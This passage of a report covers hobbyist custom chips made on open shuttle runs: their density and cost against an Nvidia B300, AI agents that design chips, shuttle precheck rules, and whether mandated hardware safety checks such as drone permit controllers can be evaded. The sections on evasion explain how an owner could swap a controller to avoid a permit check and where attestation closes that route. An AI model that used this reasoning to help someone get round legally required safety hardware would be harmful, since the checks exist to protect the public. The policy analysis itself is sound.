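Masks are also a fairly small part of the cost of developing a commercial chip. Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs* estimates that licences for ready-made circuits, development and qualification can cost several times as much as the masks, and sometimes more than ten times. Hobbyists avoid most of this by using free tools and free cells and working in their spare time. A company that sells a product has to pay its engineers and test the chip properly, so it may need a larger market than it would if masks were the only development cost.

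## How capable a chip can one person make this way?

A person using these services can make a slow processor that runs Linux, an encryption chip, a motor controller or a small neural network. They cannot make anything close to a data-centre AI chip, because the factory process is too coarse for skill to make up the difference. For more modest chips, the main limits are the designer's skill and time, and AI tools have considerably reduced how much of each is needed since 2023.

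### Density and speed

Engineers usually measure the size of a digital circuit in gates, meaning the number of two-input logic gates that would fill the same area. sky130-unofficial's *SkyWater Foundry Provided Standard Cell Libraries*, an unofficial copy of the kit's documentation, gives at least 160,000 gates per mm² for the densest cells on SkyWater's 130 nm process, including room for the wires. Without wires, 266,000 would fit.

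The cell dimensions in VLSIDA's tutorial *GlobalFoundries 180 nm MCU Open-Source PDK (gf180mcu)* allow an estimate for GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. Rows of cells are 3.92 micrometres high, against 2.72 on SkyWater's process, and cell widths increase in steps of 0.56 micrometres instead of 0.46. A gate the same number of steps wide therefore takes 1.75 times the area, which gives about 91,000 gates per mm². The 180 nm process also lacks SkyWater's local wiring layer, so wires inside the cells crowd the lowest metal layer. Allowing for that, 80,000 gates per mm² is a reasonable guess. A full wafer.space slot has 12.9 mm² inside its standard pad ring, so it would hold about a million gates.

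Memory takes up far more room. The largest ready-made block in the 180 nm kit stores 512 bytes in 0.209 mm², according to GF180MCU PDK's *gf180mcu_fd_ip_sram__sram512x8m8wm1*. Filling the whole slot with these blocks would provide 31 kilobytes, roughly ten pages of plain text. The cells that store the bits take up only about a quarter of each block, so larger custom blocks would store more in the same area. But even a slot filled entirely with storage cells would hold only 120 kilobytes.

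The same block also gives an idea of the clock speed. At 3.3 volts, it needs 9.2 nanoseconds per access under typical conditions, which allows 108 MHz. On a slow, hot chip, it needs 18.3 nanoseconds, which allows 55 MHz. For SkyWater's process, Efabless' *DFFRAM512x32* lists blocks of 512 to 2,048 bytes that run at up to 40 MHz. Current laptop processors run at several thousand MHz.

### Chips that people have designed

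The most capable chip from the open channel is probably Basilisk, a 64-bit processor system that runs Linux. Sauter, Benz and colleagues designed it with free tools and IHP's open 130 nm kit (*Basilisk*, 2025). It has a video output, four USB ports and a controller for external memory. Its processor uses RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement without a licence. In tests, the finished chips ran at 62 MHz at the normal voltage and 102 MHz at a higher one. Basilisk's 64-kilobyte cache takes up an eighth of the core, so IHP's process fits at least 15 kilobytes of memory per square millimetre, about six times as much as the ready-made blocks at 180 nm.

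Basilisk shows what the process allows, though one person would struggle to repeat it. Its designers work at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, and German public funding paid for its manufacture. At 34 mm², the chip is too big for wafer.space's largest slot and would cost tens of thousands of euros at IHP's rates.

Tiny Tapeout's *Silicon proven projects*, a list of designs that users have tested on finished chips, includes a much smaller Linux chip, a RISC-V system called KianV uLinux from the fifth and sixth runs. The list also has a copy of the Zilog Z80, a popular processor of the 1970s and 1980s, and an eight-bit counter by a nine-year-old. A tutorial on Habr, a technology site, puts Tiny Tapeout's upper limit at 16 tiles, or about 16,000 standard cells. Its judgment that this is enough only for simplified teaching processors seems too pessimistic, given the KianV design.

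The largest neural network example is OpenSpike, an image classifier on SkyWater's process. *OpenSpike* (Modaresi, Guthaus and Eshraghian, 2023) reports more than a million weights (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a speed of 48,262 images a second, though these figures may come from simulation rather than a finished chip. Smaller attempts have gone through Tiny Tapeout. *Ankhdjet* (2026) lists two circuits that multiply matrices whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, as some compressed language models do. It also describes a memory block whose masks contain the weights, so they don't need to be loaded but can't be changed after manufacture.

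*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) reports a student design that combines a small RISC-V processor with AES-128, a standard encryption method. The design takes up only about 1% of the area of a full wafer.space slot.

| Design | Process | Area | Clock | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basilisk, Linux processor system | IHP 130 nm | 34 mm² | 62 MHz | Measured on finished chips |
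| OpenSpike, neural network | SkyWater 130 nm | 33.3 mm² | 40 MHz | Sent for manufacture |
| Student AES-128 design | SkyWater 130 nm | 0.15 mm² | 57 MHz | Sent for manufacture |

A single Tiny Tapeout tile, the cheapest purchase, holds only a small circuit. *An Open-Source LFSR-Based Stochastic Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neuron in SkyWater 130 nm* (2026) describes one artificial neuron that uses 917 standard cells and fills 70% of a tile.

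### Comparison with a data-centre AI chip

Nvidia's B300 is a suitable chip for comparison. The research group Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 13.5 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and its price at roughly $40,000. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total. Their peak speed is therefore

operations per second = multiply-add units × 2 × clock rate,

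where the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately.

How many of these units would fit in a full slot at 180 nm? Assume that a 4-bit unit takes 500 gates: about 100 for the multiplier, and the rest for the adder, the running total and the registers that hold the inputs. A million gates then make 2,000 units, provided the designer uses the whole area for arithmetic and leaves out memory and control circuits. Assume also a clock of 100 MHz, close to the typical speed of the kit's memory. One die would reach

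2,000 × 2 × 100 million = 400 billion operations a second.

Dividing the B300's speed by this gives 33,750 dies. At $8 each they cost $270,000, enough to buy six B300s. This assumes that every die works and that 4-bit whole numbers are as useful as the B300's 4-bit floating-point numbers. The cost leaves out packaging, circuit boards, memory chips and assembly. The guess of 500 gates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even with 250 gates the dies would cost over three times as much as a B300.

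Power can be estimated from the neuron design, whose cells take up the area of about 2,800 simple gates. Its layout tools predict that it will draw 0.7 milliwatts at 50 MHz and 1.8 volts. At the same power per gate per clock cycle, a million gates at 100 MHz would draw half a watt. Power rises with the square of the voltage, and the larger transistors at 180 nm have perhaps 1.4 times the electrical load. At 3.3 volts the die would therefore draw about 2.3 watts, and all 33,750 dies about 80 kilowatts. OpenSpike's figure of 56.8 billion operations a second per watt gives a higher total, about 240 kilowatts. One B300 draws about 1.4 kilowatts.

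A designer could save power by running the dies at 1.8 volts. At that voltage the kit's memory runs at only 42 MHz, so matching the B300 would take about 80,000 dies and $640,000. Total power would fall to about 23 kilowatts, still about 16 times the B300's.

| | One die | 33,750 dies | One B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second | 400 billion | 13.5 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
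| Price | $8 | $270,000 | About $40,000 |
| Power | About 2.3 W | About 80 kW | About 1.4 kW |
| External memory traffic per second | 124 MB | 4.2 TB | 8 TB |

These numbers understate the gap because the arithmetic units also need a constant supply of data. A language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 2 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Storing it on the dies themselves, at 31 kilobytes each, would take about 64,000 dies, with no room left for arithmetic.

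The weights would therefore have to sit in separate memory chips. The last row of the table assumes that every die has a memory controller as fast as Basilisk's. The total is about half the B300's figure, which is surprisingly good, but reaching it would require buying memory chips, mounting them next to each of 33,750 dies and supplying them with power.

The dies would also have to exchange results, since each would hold only a small piece of the model. Basilisk's link to other chips carries 62 million bits a second. At that speed, a die would have to perform about 100,000 operations for every 16-bit number it sent to keep its arithmetic units busy. More connections would help, but wafer.space's full slot allows at most 168 contact pads, and some of those have to carry power. Shuttle customers can't buy packaging like that of Nvidia's B300, which joins two very large dies and eight stacks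 of memory on a silicon base with thousands of fine wires.

Training a large model would be even harder. According to Epoch AI, training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of AI chips. Matching 10,000 B300s would take about 340 million dies, or 240,000 wafers.

### What a lone designer can manage

A digital designer has to learn a hardware description language, get used to circuits in which everything happens at once, write tests, and fix the errors that the layout tools report. With a template and an instructor, a beginner can get through all this in an afternoon for a very small design. A Tiny Tapeout workshop at the University of Sheffield, for more than 120 students from ten universities, required no experience and let each student submit a design the same day. In October 2026, 90 people at a three-day event in Latvia submitted 75 designs, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Chipathon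 2026 at Riga Technical University*. These counts show that beginners can produce a file that a factory will accept. It is harder to tell whether the chips work or whether the students could have managed alone.

A processor takes much longer. Each complete attempt at Basilisk's layout took about a day of computing time, after more than two hours of synthesis, so Sauter and colleagues could try only a few changes a week. They also had to improve the free tools. Their changes to synthesis cut the area of the cells by more than a third and raised the estimated clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz.

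Later designers don't have to repeat that work, because the source files are public. The same team used its improved tools for a simple 5 mm² microcontroller, which took under an hour to lay out and runs at 80 MHz. It is far easier for one person to add their own circuit to a published processor than to design a whole chip from scratch.

First attempts often fail, even for professionals. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that only 5% of respondents on custom chip projects had first-silicon success (a first manufactured version good enough for production), down from 14.4% in 2024. The survey is a poor guide to hobby projects, though. Its companion summary, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, counts 320 respondents on custom chip projects and notes strong participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators. Still, a small design isn't necessarily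 safer. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017) cites an earlier survey in which smaller designs were less likely to work the first time.

The best-known early failures on the open channel came from the tools. A chip's flip-flops copy their inputs at each tick of the clock. If the tick reaches one flip-flop slightly late, the next value may already have arrived, and the flip-flop stores that one instead. Engineers call this a hold violation. Slowing the clock doesn't fix it, because the error happens around a single tick.

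Early versions of Efabless's OpenLane could report success on designs that contained such errors. In October 2021, after the first two free runs had closed, someone posting as Jeff (2021) warned designers in *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects* that the fault had probably affected digital designs on both runs. Tiny Tapeout's *Split Flops* describes a way of building flip-flops that avoids the problem altogether, with some drawbacks, for designers who don't trust their tools.

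Later results were better. Efabless's standard frame passed all its tests on the first GlobalFoundries run, according to slides from a 2023 meeting, Open Source EDA Birds of a Feather. But nobody publishes a failure rate for the designs inside the frames, and one can't be calculated from Tiny Tapeout's list of working projects because it leaves out the failures. A hobbyist whose chip fails has to buy another slot and wait about six more months, so someone who wants a working chip should probably budget for two attempts.

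### Chips designed with AI

Language models can now do much of the designer's work. In the first well-known case, *Chip-Chat* (2023), Jason Blocklove and three colleagues developed a small 8-bit processor in conversation with a model, and a foundry made the chip. The engineers directed the work throughout, and the method depended on their feedback.

By 2025, researchers were giving models access to the design tools, so the models could run a test, read the error and try again. *Spec2RTL-Agent* (2025) turned standards documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology into circuit code with up to 75% fewer human interventions than earlier methods, but it did not produce a layout. Allam, Mansour and Shalan (2025) built *ASIC-Agent*, a team of AI agents that write the code, test it, run OpenLane and place the result in Efabless's frame, which is nearly all of a shuttle customer's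 work. They scored the system on a benchmark of design tasks but did not make any chips.

In March 2026, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a company called Verkor had given its system a 219-word list of requirements, along with manuals and a standard set of tools. Twelve hours later, the system had produced several versions of a complete 32-bit RISC-V processor, each as a finished layout. The fastest runs at 1.48 GHz and performs about as well as a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011.

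The system checked this design fairly strictly, running test programs on both its simulated circuit and Spike, a standard software model of a RISC-V processor, and comparing every change to the processor's registers and memory. In one test, the wrong register changed. Without human help, the system traced the fault to an instruction that the circuit should have discarded after a jump, then repaired the circuit. However, Krishna and colleagues found that the requirements had to be very precise. When they left out a limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction, the processor was sometimes much slower.

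Verkor did not make the chip, and no factory could, because the layout uses the 7 nm university kit ASAP7, which SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* describes as a research aid only. The 1.48 GHz speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast the processor would run at 130 nm. A 130 nm version should still be practical to make. The system used OpenROAD, which also lays out chips for SkyWater's 130 nm process, and open processors at that node need as little as 2 mm².

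Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported a new version that handles tasks 80 times larger, and credited the improvement to a redesigned system and AI models released in April. The system's main product is VerTQ, an accelerator for part of running a language model, which it produced in 80 hours from a published compression method and a page of instructions. It fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose logic the owner can rewire after manufacture, and tested it in simulation with data from a real language model. Because the simulation was slow, the longest full test covered only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

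The same system designed an AES encryption core and checked it against official test cases and about 100,000 random ones. When asked to move the core from an FPGA to ASAP7, it redesigned the central tables to suit the new technology. Verkor did not report manufacturing any of these designs. By this stage, Krishna and colleagues considered human review the main bottleneck.

*LACE* (2026), published in August, however, surveys earlier methods and concludes that none can generate systems as large as a RISC-V processor with a high success rate. This conclusion and Verkor's report can both be right, because most of the surveyed methods date from 2023 and 2024, and Verkor doesn't say how often its system fails. A hobbyist who can make several attempts and test them against a reference such as Spike doesn't need a high success rate.

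Beginners with AI help have produced chip layouts for manufacturing processes that are open to private customers. Krupp, Venn and Wehn (2026), in *From RTL to Prompt Coding*, gave 18 German high-school students 90 minutes and a chatbot that writes circuit code. Only four had programmed before. Working in eight groups, the students designed chips that draw pictures on a screen, such as a steerable car and an aquarium with swimming fish. All eight designs worked in simulation, and Tiny Tapeout's tools turned each into a finished 130 nm layout.

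These were easy designs, with 41 to 126 lines of code, and the chatbot started from a template that already contained the video timing. Two designs became too large for their tiles, which the chatbot couldn't fix, so an instructor had to intervene.

A 2026 student competition, described by Mirfasihi and colleagues, was a harder test. Over four stages of about a month each, 604 participants in 108 teams used language models to extend a small RISC-V processor. More than two thirds of the participants had never used Verilog, the hardware description language. Designs were judged by simulation, timing analysis and the usual layout checks. Only 22 teams finished. The two winning designs, one of them the AES chip described above, passed every layout check and went to ChipFoundry for manufacture.

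The competition had no group working without AI, and the students also had mentors, templates and a deadline, so we can't tell from it how much the models helped. But the results suggest that AI makes it easy to start a chip, and that most beginners still gave up or failed somewhere between the first code and a finished layout. The students mostly directed ordinary language models themselves, whereas Verkor's system runs the whole sequence on its own. If such systems become widely available, many more beginners should be able to finish.

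### Jobs within reach

Small controllers are the easiest useful chips to make this way. FOSS EDA Tools' list of designs from Google's first free run includes a controller for motors and moving machinery. The 180 nm process suits motor control particularly well because it has higher-voltage transistors. The slow clock hardly matters, since a motor responds thousands of times more slowly than the chip.

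Sensors and simple radios are also possible, though analogue circuits take more skill to design and the AI systems described above produce only digital ones. The first free run included a 1.3 to 3.6 GHz frequency generator for amateur satellites. Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025) mentions a transmitter for long-distance amateur radio. One person could also make a chip that encrypts data or checks a digital signature, as long as it doesn't have to run at data-centre speeds.

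Small neural networks also fit, for jobs such as recognising a spoken word or a simple image. Training or running large AI models is out of reach at these nodes, even with better design tools. For example, an AI system designed VerTQ in 80 hours, but the circuit would take up an estimated 5.7 mm² on a 16 nm process. If area grows with the square of the node label, which is only a rough rule, it would need about 720 mm² at 180 nm, or the usable area of 56 full wafer.space slots. To make it as one small chip, its owner would have to sign a foundry's confidentiality agreement and pay for a much newer process. At Europractice's standard price for 12 nm, 5.7 mm² would cost about €157,000.

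## When would leaving out a mandated feature work?

Leaving out a legally required safety circuit works when nothing outside the chip checks that the circuit is there. A custom chip would work in that case, but so would an ordinary microcontroller, a small general-purpose computer on a chip that costs a dollar or two. The omission fails when another party demands cryptographic evidence of what the chip is, or when the circuit sits inside a part that the owner can neither replace nor do without. Most detailed proposals for such circuits concern data-centre AI chips, which nobody could make on these shared wafer runs.

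### What the proposals would require

The broadest proposal is for hardware that acts only after checking a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a provable contract in *Provably safe systems* (2023). People first write precise rules for what a device may do. Anyone who wants the device to act, including an AI system, must then supply a mathematical proof that the action follows the rules. A checker in the device enables the action only if every step of the proof is valid. The rules can also require a digital signature, such as a permit from a regulator, or confine the device to a certain area.

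The checker could be small, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that takes 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Writing the rules is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro don't claim to know how to specify "don't harm humans" formally, and suggest starting with simpler rules, such as requiring valid credentials to get into a computer.

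This proposal would reach small controllers, since it covers drones, robots, graphics processors (GPUs), DNA synthesisers and factories, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. In one example, a terrorist group wants to spread a virus by drone. The DNA synthesiser, the AI chips and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they worked, so any of the three could block the attack. But Tegmark and Omohundro wrote a manifesto rather than a draft law, and they don't define which chips it would cover.

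In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a narrower system. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second chip that handles everything going in and out. The guarantee processor could sign statements about the AI chip's work, such as how much computing went into training a model. It could also enforce rules, such as by blocking unlicensed large training runs, and stop the AI chip if the owner skipped a regular update. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret signing key and, optionally, blow tiny fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building this into new chips, retrofitting existing ones, and using firmware or software alone.

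Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, leave states to negotiate the threshold above which a chip would need the mandated feature, but they aim at the most powerful data-centre chips. They think regulators could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, although the best of these are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips. A controller made at 180 nm would fall far below any such threshold. Aarne and Petrie also discuss putting the mechanism into drones and DNA synthesis machines, but they call binding rules for military drones speculative.

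The US Chip Security Act is the closest of the three to becoming law, and it requires the least. A July 2025 draft (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) covers advanced chips and computers in a few export-control classes, and only when someone exports them or transfers them abroad. It excludes products not marketed for AI data centres. It also excludes companies that manufacture chips without designing them, so foundries would have no duties under it.

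The bill also does not necessarily require a circuit. The draft explicitly states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to mandate location-checking hardware, a kill switch or geofencing (a block on working outside a permitted area). The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, cites the clause on kill switches to answer critics who fear a backdoor. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which accepts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. An exporter could therefore sell an unmodified chip and still comply, as long as the department accepted audits.

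Industry has still resisted the tracking requirements, which the Semiconductor Industry Association called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

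As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. If Congress passes the bill that month with the committee's deadlines, the first requirements will be due by December 2027. The committee's text makes requirements for stronger mechanisms optional, and Rehman calculates that they could take about four years.

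It is unclear whether any law in force requires a small controller to check a permit or a proof before it acts. The nearest well-known rules apply to whole products and leave the choice of chip to the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration's remote identification rule requires most new drones to broadcast their identity and position, and to be unable to take off if the broadcasting equipment fails a self-test. The production requirements exempt home-built drones, whose owners can attach a broadcasting module instead. The European Union has required immobilisers in new cars since the late 1990s.

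### A drone that needs a permit

A law could go further and require every drone's motor controller to check a permit before turning the motors. The motor controller is the chip that switches current between a motor's coils in step with its rotation. An aviation authority would sign each permit with a secret key. The controller would hold the matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. Without a valid permit, the controller would send no current and the drone would stay on the ground.

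Now suppose the owner replaces the controller with one that has no permit check. Will the drone fly?

### If nothing outside the controller checks it

The drone still flies with a replacement controller that leaves out the mandated feature, because a motor is only wire and magnets and turns for any controller that supplies current in the right order. The replacement needs no secret, because the original held only a public key, which the replacement doesn't use. It is also a simpler chip than the original.

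Proof-checking hardware has the same weakness. A proof about the original controller doesn't apply to a drone whose owner has removed that controller. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. By this standard, nobody could prove "no drone flies without a permit" from the controller's design alone. They also call for tamper sensors and networks of devices that help detect intrusion, but a drone that depended on such a network would no longer be free of outside checks.

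Leaving out a mandated feature works only if the owner can reach and replace the drone's controller and the rest of the drone accepts the new part. Hobby drones generally meet both conditions, since many people build them from separately sold parts.

The owner also has to avoid inspection. This is easy with a few drones and hard with many. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished guarantee processors to catch compromised ones. If a batch contained 1,000 of these, the chance of testing at least one would be

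1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If inspectors checked drones at the same rate, someone with 20 altered drones would face a chance of only about 2%.

A company selling thousands of drones is much easier to police than an individual. Inspectors can buy one of its drones and take it apart, and the company has a business to lose. A mandate could bring most drones into the permit system, even if a determined individual could avoid it. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one person could do with a few drones.

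### If another party demands attestation

A chip uses attestation to give another party cryptographic evidence of what it is and what software it runs. In the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. To request evidence later, the other party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number together with a description of its software, and the other party checks the signature and the certificate. A recording of an earlier answer fails this check because the number is different each time.

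A replacement controller fails this test because it lacks a valid key. A controller only has to verify a signature to check a permit, but it has to produce one for attestation. Someone could use open kits, free tools and a shuttle to make an exact copy of the circuit, and the copy still couldn't produce a valid signature. Petrie and colleagues can also propose publishing the whole design of their guarantee processor because its security would rest on the keys and the enclosure.

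The keys therefore have to stay secret even from people who own the chips. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Apple's Secure Enclave, a protected area in Apple chips that stores keys, as an existing step in this direction. The issuer must also give keys only to manufacturers of compliant chips and be able to revoke any that leak.

The evidence must also come from the chip that runs the motors. Petrie and colleagues say it is very difficult to ensure, and to show others, that nobody can swap the chip out of a military drone during a conflict. Aarne and Petrie add that a foreign government would want to verify the installation without learning too much about the rest of the drone, and leave this as an open question.

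Above all, the party checking a drone's key has to control something the drone needs. A delivery company could shut a drone without a valid key out of its network and charging stations. An air traffic service could refuse it clearance, but the drone could still fly. A drone flown by radio within the pilot's sight doesn't need access to anyone else's systems. For such drones, attestation would mostly help the authorities distinguish compliant aircraft from others, which they would still have to find and stop.

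AI developers have much more to withhold. Petrie and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer encrypts a model so that only approved devices can decrypt and run it. A chip without a valid key cannot run the model, even if the hardware works well. A drone manufacturer could encrypt its navigation software in the same way, but this would have little effect while free flight software is easy to get.

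### If nobody can replace the part with the check

The permit check could instead go into a chip that the drone needs for a more demanding job. An autonomous drone, for example, might have a powerful processor that recognises obstacles and plans a route. If the permit check were on the same die, an owner who removed the chip to avoid the check would lose the processor too, and a 130 nm replacement would be far too slow to do its work.

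The mandate works only if every manufacturer of suitable processors includes the check, few older ones without it are available, and the check is hard to disable on the chip itself. The owner must also need the processor, which a person flying by radio does not. A regulator might control autonomous flight this way, but not flight in general, because motor control is too simple to require a chip that is hard to make.

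AI chips are the best candidates, because hardly anyone can manufacture the chip the owner wants, and the enclosure joins it to the guarantee processor. The protection still depends on how firmly the two are joined. A guarantee processor is a fairly modest chip, and Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from published designs such as OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. If nothing bound it to the AI chip beside it on the circuit board, the owner would be in nearly the same position as the drone's owner. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof enclosure, and would then need regular inspection.

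### AI computing and physical devices

Leaving a mandated feature out of a 130 nm or 180 nm chip hardly matters for governing large-scale AI computing, because such chips cannot replace data-centre chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only the most compute-intensive AI development, and that motivated people will always find some computing power outside it. Aarne and Petrie worry about stockpiles of existing AI chips and about someone secretly manufacturing powerful chips without the mechanism. To prevent secret manufacture, they would register chip factories and inspect them at random. Open shuttles at old nodes do not significantly increase either risk.

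Leaving out a mandated feature is more likely to work in physical devices, because chips made on old processes are fast enough to control a motor, a lock or a valve. How much the omission matters also depends on the rule's aim. A rule on AI computing can still work if a few chips lack the feature, since the most powerful models need so many chips, but one such chip could defeat a rule meant to prevent even a single dangerous drone flight.

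Regulators nevertheless have more leverage over some devices than over drones. Aarne and Petrie suggest building rules into DNA synthesis equipment to block sequences from extremely dangerous pathogens. A synthesiser uses up specialised chemicals, so suppliers could require attestation from the machine before each delivery. Nobody has similar leverage over a drone that runs on an ordinary rechargeable battery.

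### What does custom silicon add?

Someone who wants a motor controller without a permit check doesn't need to design a chip. Most drone motor controllers are microcontrollers running a motor-control program, so the owner could load a different program or buy another microcontroller. A rewirable chip, or FPGA, offers more freedom and speed. The table compares these options with a wafer.space slot, using rough prices for small, common types of stock parts.

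| | Stock microcontroller | Small FPGA | Custom chip from wafer.space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $0.10 to $10 each | About $2 to $50 each | $3,000 to $8,000 per slot |
| Delay | Days | Days | 4 to 6 months per attempt |
| Quantity | One or more | One or more | 1,000 dies |
| Traceability | The seller has a record of a standard part; the program stays with the owner | The seller has a record of a standard part; the circuit stays with the owner | The operator has the customer's order, and the layout goes to both the operator and the foundry |

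A hundred drones with four motors each need 400 controllers. Microcontrollers at $2 each would cost $800 in total and arrive within days. The cheapest wafer.space slot costs $3,000 without packaging, and the first version may not work. A second attempt would raise the total to $6,000 and the wait to roughly a year. Even if the first attempt succeeded and the customer used all 1,000 dies, each die would cost $3, which is $1 more than a microcontroller.

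Custom silicon can combine functions on one die or reduce power use, but neither helps much with leaving out a permit check. Custom silicon would help much more than stock parts only if the law restricted stock parts too. A government might, for instance, require manufacturers to sell only microcontrollers that run nothing but approved programs. Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder measure for consumer AI chips: a small tax on general-purpose capability, to encourage manufacturers to sell devices more like games consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software.

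Applying such a rule to microcontrollers would affect washing machines, toys, thermostats and most other electrical goods. It would also take a long time to work. Aarne and Petrie doubt that restricting new consumer graphics cards would hamper malicious users much, because recalling the existing ones would probably be impractical. The problem is far worse for microcontrollers, because manufacturers sell tens of billions of them a year and people could keep using old stock or take chips out of discarded appliances.

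### How much do shuttles matter?

Shuttles could undermine a future law that did cover microcontrollers and FPGAs, which is the best reason to worry about them. As old stock ran down, people could still use a shuttle to buy new chips without the feature, a thousand at a time. Someone would have to design such a chip only once, because anyone with the layout file could order it again, and AI tools are reducing the skill needed for the first design. A law modelled on the Chip Security Act draft would miss this route, because the draft places no duties on foundries that don't design chips, and a person making chips for their own use doesn't market them for anything.

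However, shuttles make no difference in any of the drone examples. If nothing outside the controller checks for the mandated feature, a microcontroller works as well as a custom chip. If another party demands attestation, both lack the key. If the check is on the same die as a processor the drone needs, neither can replace that processor. The shuttle is also the slowest and most expensive of the three options in the table, and the only one that requires the customer to send a complete drawing of the chip to two companies before it is made, so people trying to evade a law would have good reason to avoid it.

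At present, the case against worrying is much stronger. For shuttles to become important, a government would have to restrict stock microcontrollers and FPGAs, keep them restricted until old supplies became scarce, and still let shuttle operators make whatever customers sent them. Neither the guarantee processor proposal nor the Chip Security Act would do any of this. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan could create these conditions if governments applied it to every component of a sensitive device, but the plan doesn't describe such a rule.

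## What does a shuttle operator check before making a chip?

Shuttle operators currently accept almost any design that a factory can manufacture. Tiny Tapeout, wafer.space and ChipFoundry all test designs automatically for manufacturing faults, but none of their published tests checks what the circuit does. Checks on customers are also light. Tiny Tapeout relies mostly on promises customers make when they accept its terms, and it is unclear what the other two ask for.

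### Tests on the layout file

Customers of wafer.space run a free program called the precheck on their own computers, then upload the layout file to a platform that runs the program again. Ansell (2026) explained in *Run 2 Deadline Update and Reminder* that a design for the second wafer run counted as submitted once it had passed. The published steps don't include approval by a person. In FOSSi Foundation's *A powerful and versatile ASIC infrastructure library*, Ansell says the aim is to make sure that every design is manufacturable.

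Some checks concern the file itself. According to VLSIDA's LibreLane tutorial, the outermost cell of a wafer.space design must be named chip_top, start at (0, 0) and use a unit of 0.001 micrometres. The operator's software might not find a design with the wrong name, and the wrong unit could make every shape too large or too small. Tiny Tapeout also rejects layouts made for a different factory's process.

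The design must then fit the area assigned to it. A full wafer.space slot measures 3.93 by 5.12 mm, and the customer may use all of it except a margin of about 0.025 mm on each side, according to wafer.space's *GF180MCU Slot Sizes* (2026). Anything larger could overlap the next design or the path of the saw. ChipFoundry's customers instead place their designs in an empty area inside Caravel, a frame the company took over from Efabless. ChipFoundry's *cf-precheck* compares the layout with a clean copy of the frame and reports any change outside the customer's area.

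Tiny Tapeout has to be stricter about where designers place pins and wires because hundreds of designs share one die. Its *Analog Specs* forbids designers to move the pins in its templates, since the shared wiring ends at those points. Each design takes its power from vertical metal strips at least 1.2 micrometres wide. On SkyWater's process, designers may not use the top metal layer, because it carries the power grid for the whole chip and a stray wire there could cut off other people's designs.

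All three operators run the design rule check. wafer.space and ChipFoundry also test metal density, the share of each layer that metal covers. The foundry polishes the wafer flat between layers, and crowded and sparse areas wear down at different rates, which can spoil the layers above. IHP's *Precheck (Minimal) DRC rules* sets typical limits, requiring each of the five lower metal layers to cover 35 to 60% of the whole chip and 25 to 75% of any square 0.8 mm across. Its 112 rules leave out the antenna rules against long wires that collect charge.

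ChipFoundry also compares the layout with the netlist. The tutorial doesn't list this check among wafer.space's tests, and Crowd Supply's *GF180MCU Run 2* tells customers to do it themselves before they submit. Leaving it to customers is reasonable if the operator mainly wants to protect the run, because a wrong connection inside a private die harms only the person who designed it.

| Check | Fault it catches | Tiny Tapeout | wafer.space | ChipFoundry |
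|---|---|---|---|---|
| File format and names | Software cannot find or scale the design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size and boundary | The design runs into its neighbours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design rules | The foundry cannot reliably make the shapes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metal density | Uneven polishing | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Antenna rules | Charge destroys transistors during manufacture | Yes, for digital designs | Yes | Not listed |
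| Layout against netlist | Missing or wrong connections | Yes, for digital designs | Left to the customer | Yes |
| Pin positions | The design does not connect to the shared frame | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Open licence | Others may not lawfully publish or reuse the design | Required by its terms | Not listed | Not listed |

Efabless's older precheck tested for an approved licence. It also searched the project's files for words that Efabless considered non-inclusive, and designers were told to remove "blacklist", "whitelist" and "slave". A design could therefore fail because of the words in its files, but the precheck did not test whether the circuit worked as intended.

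### Does anyone ask what the circuit does?

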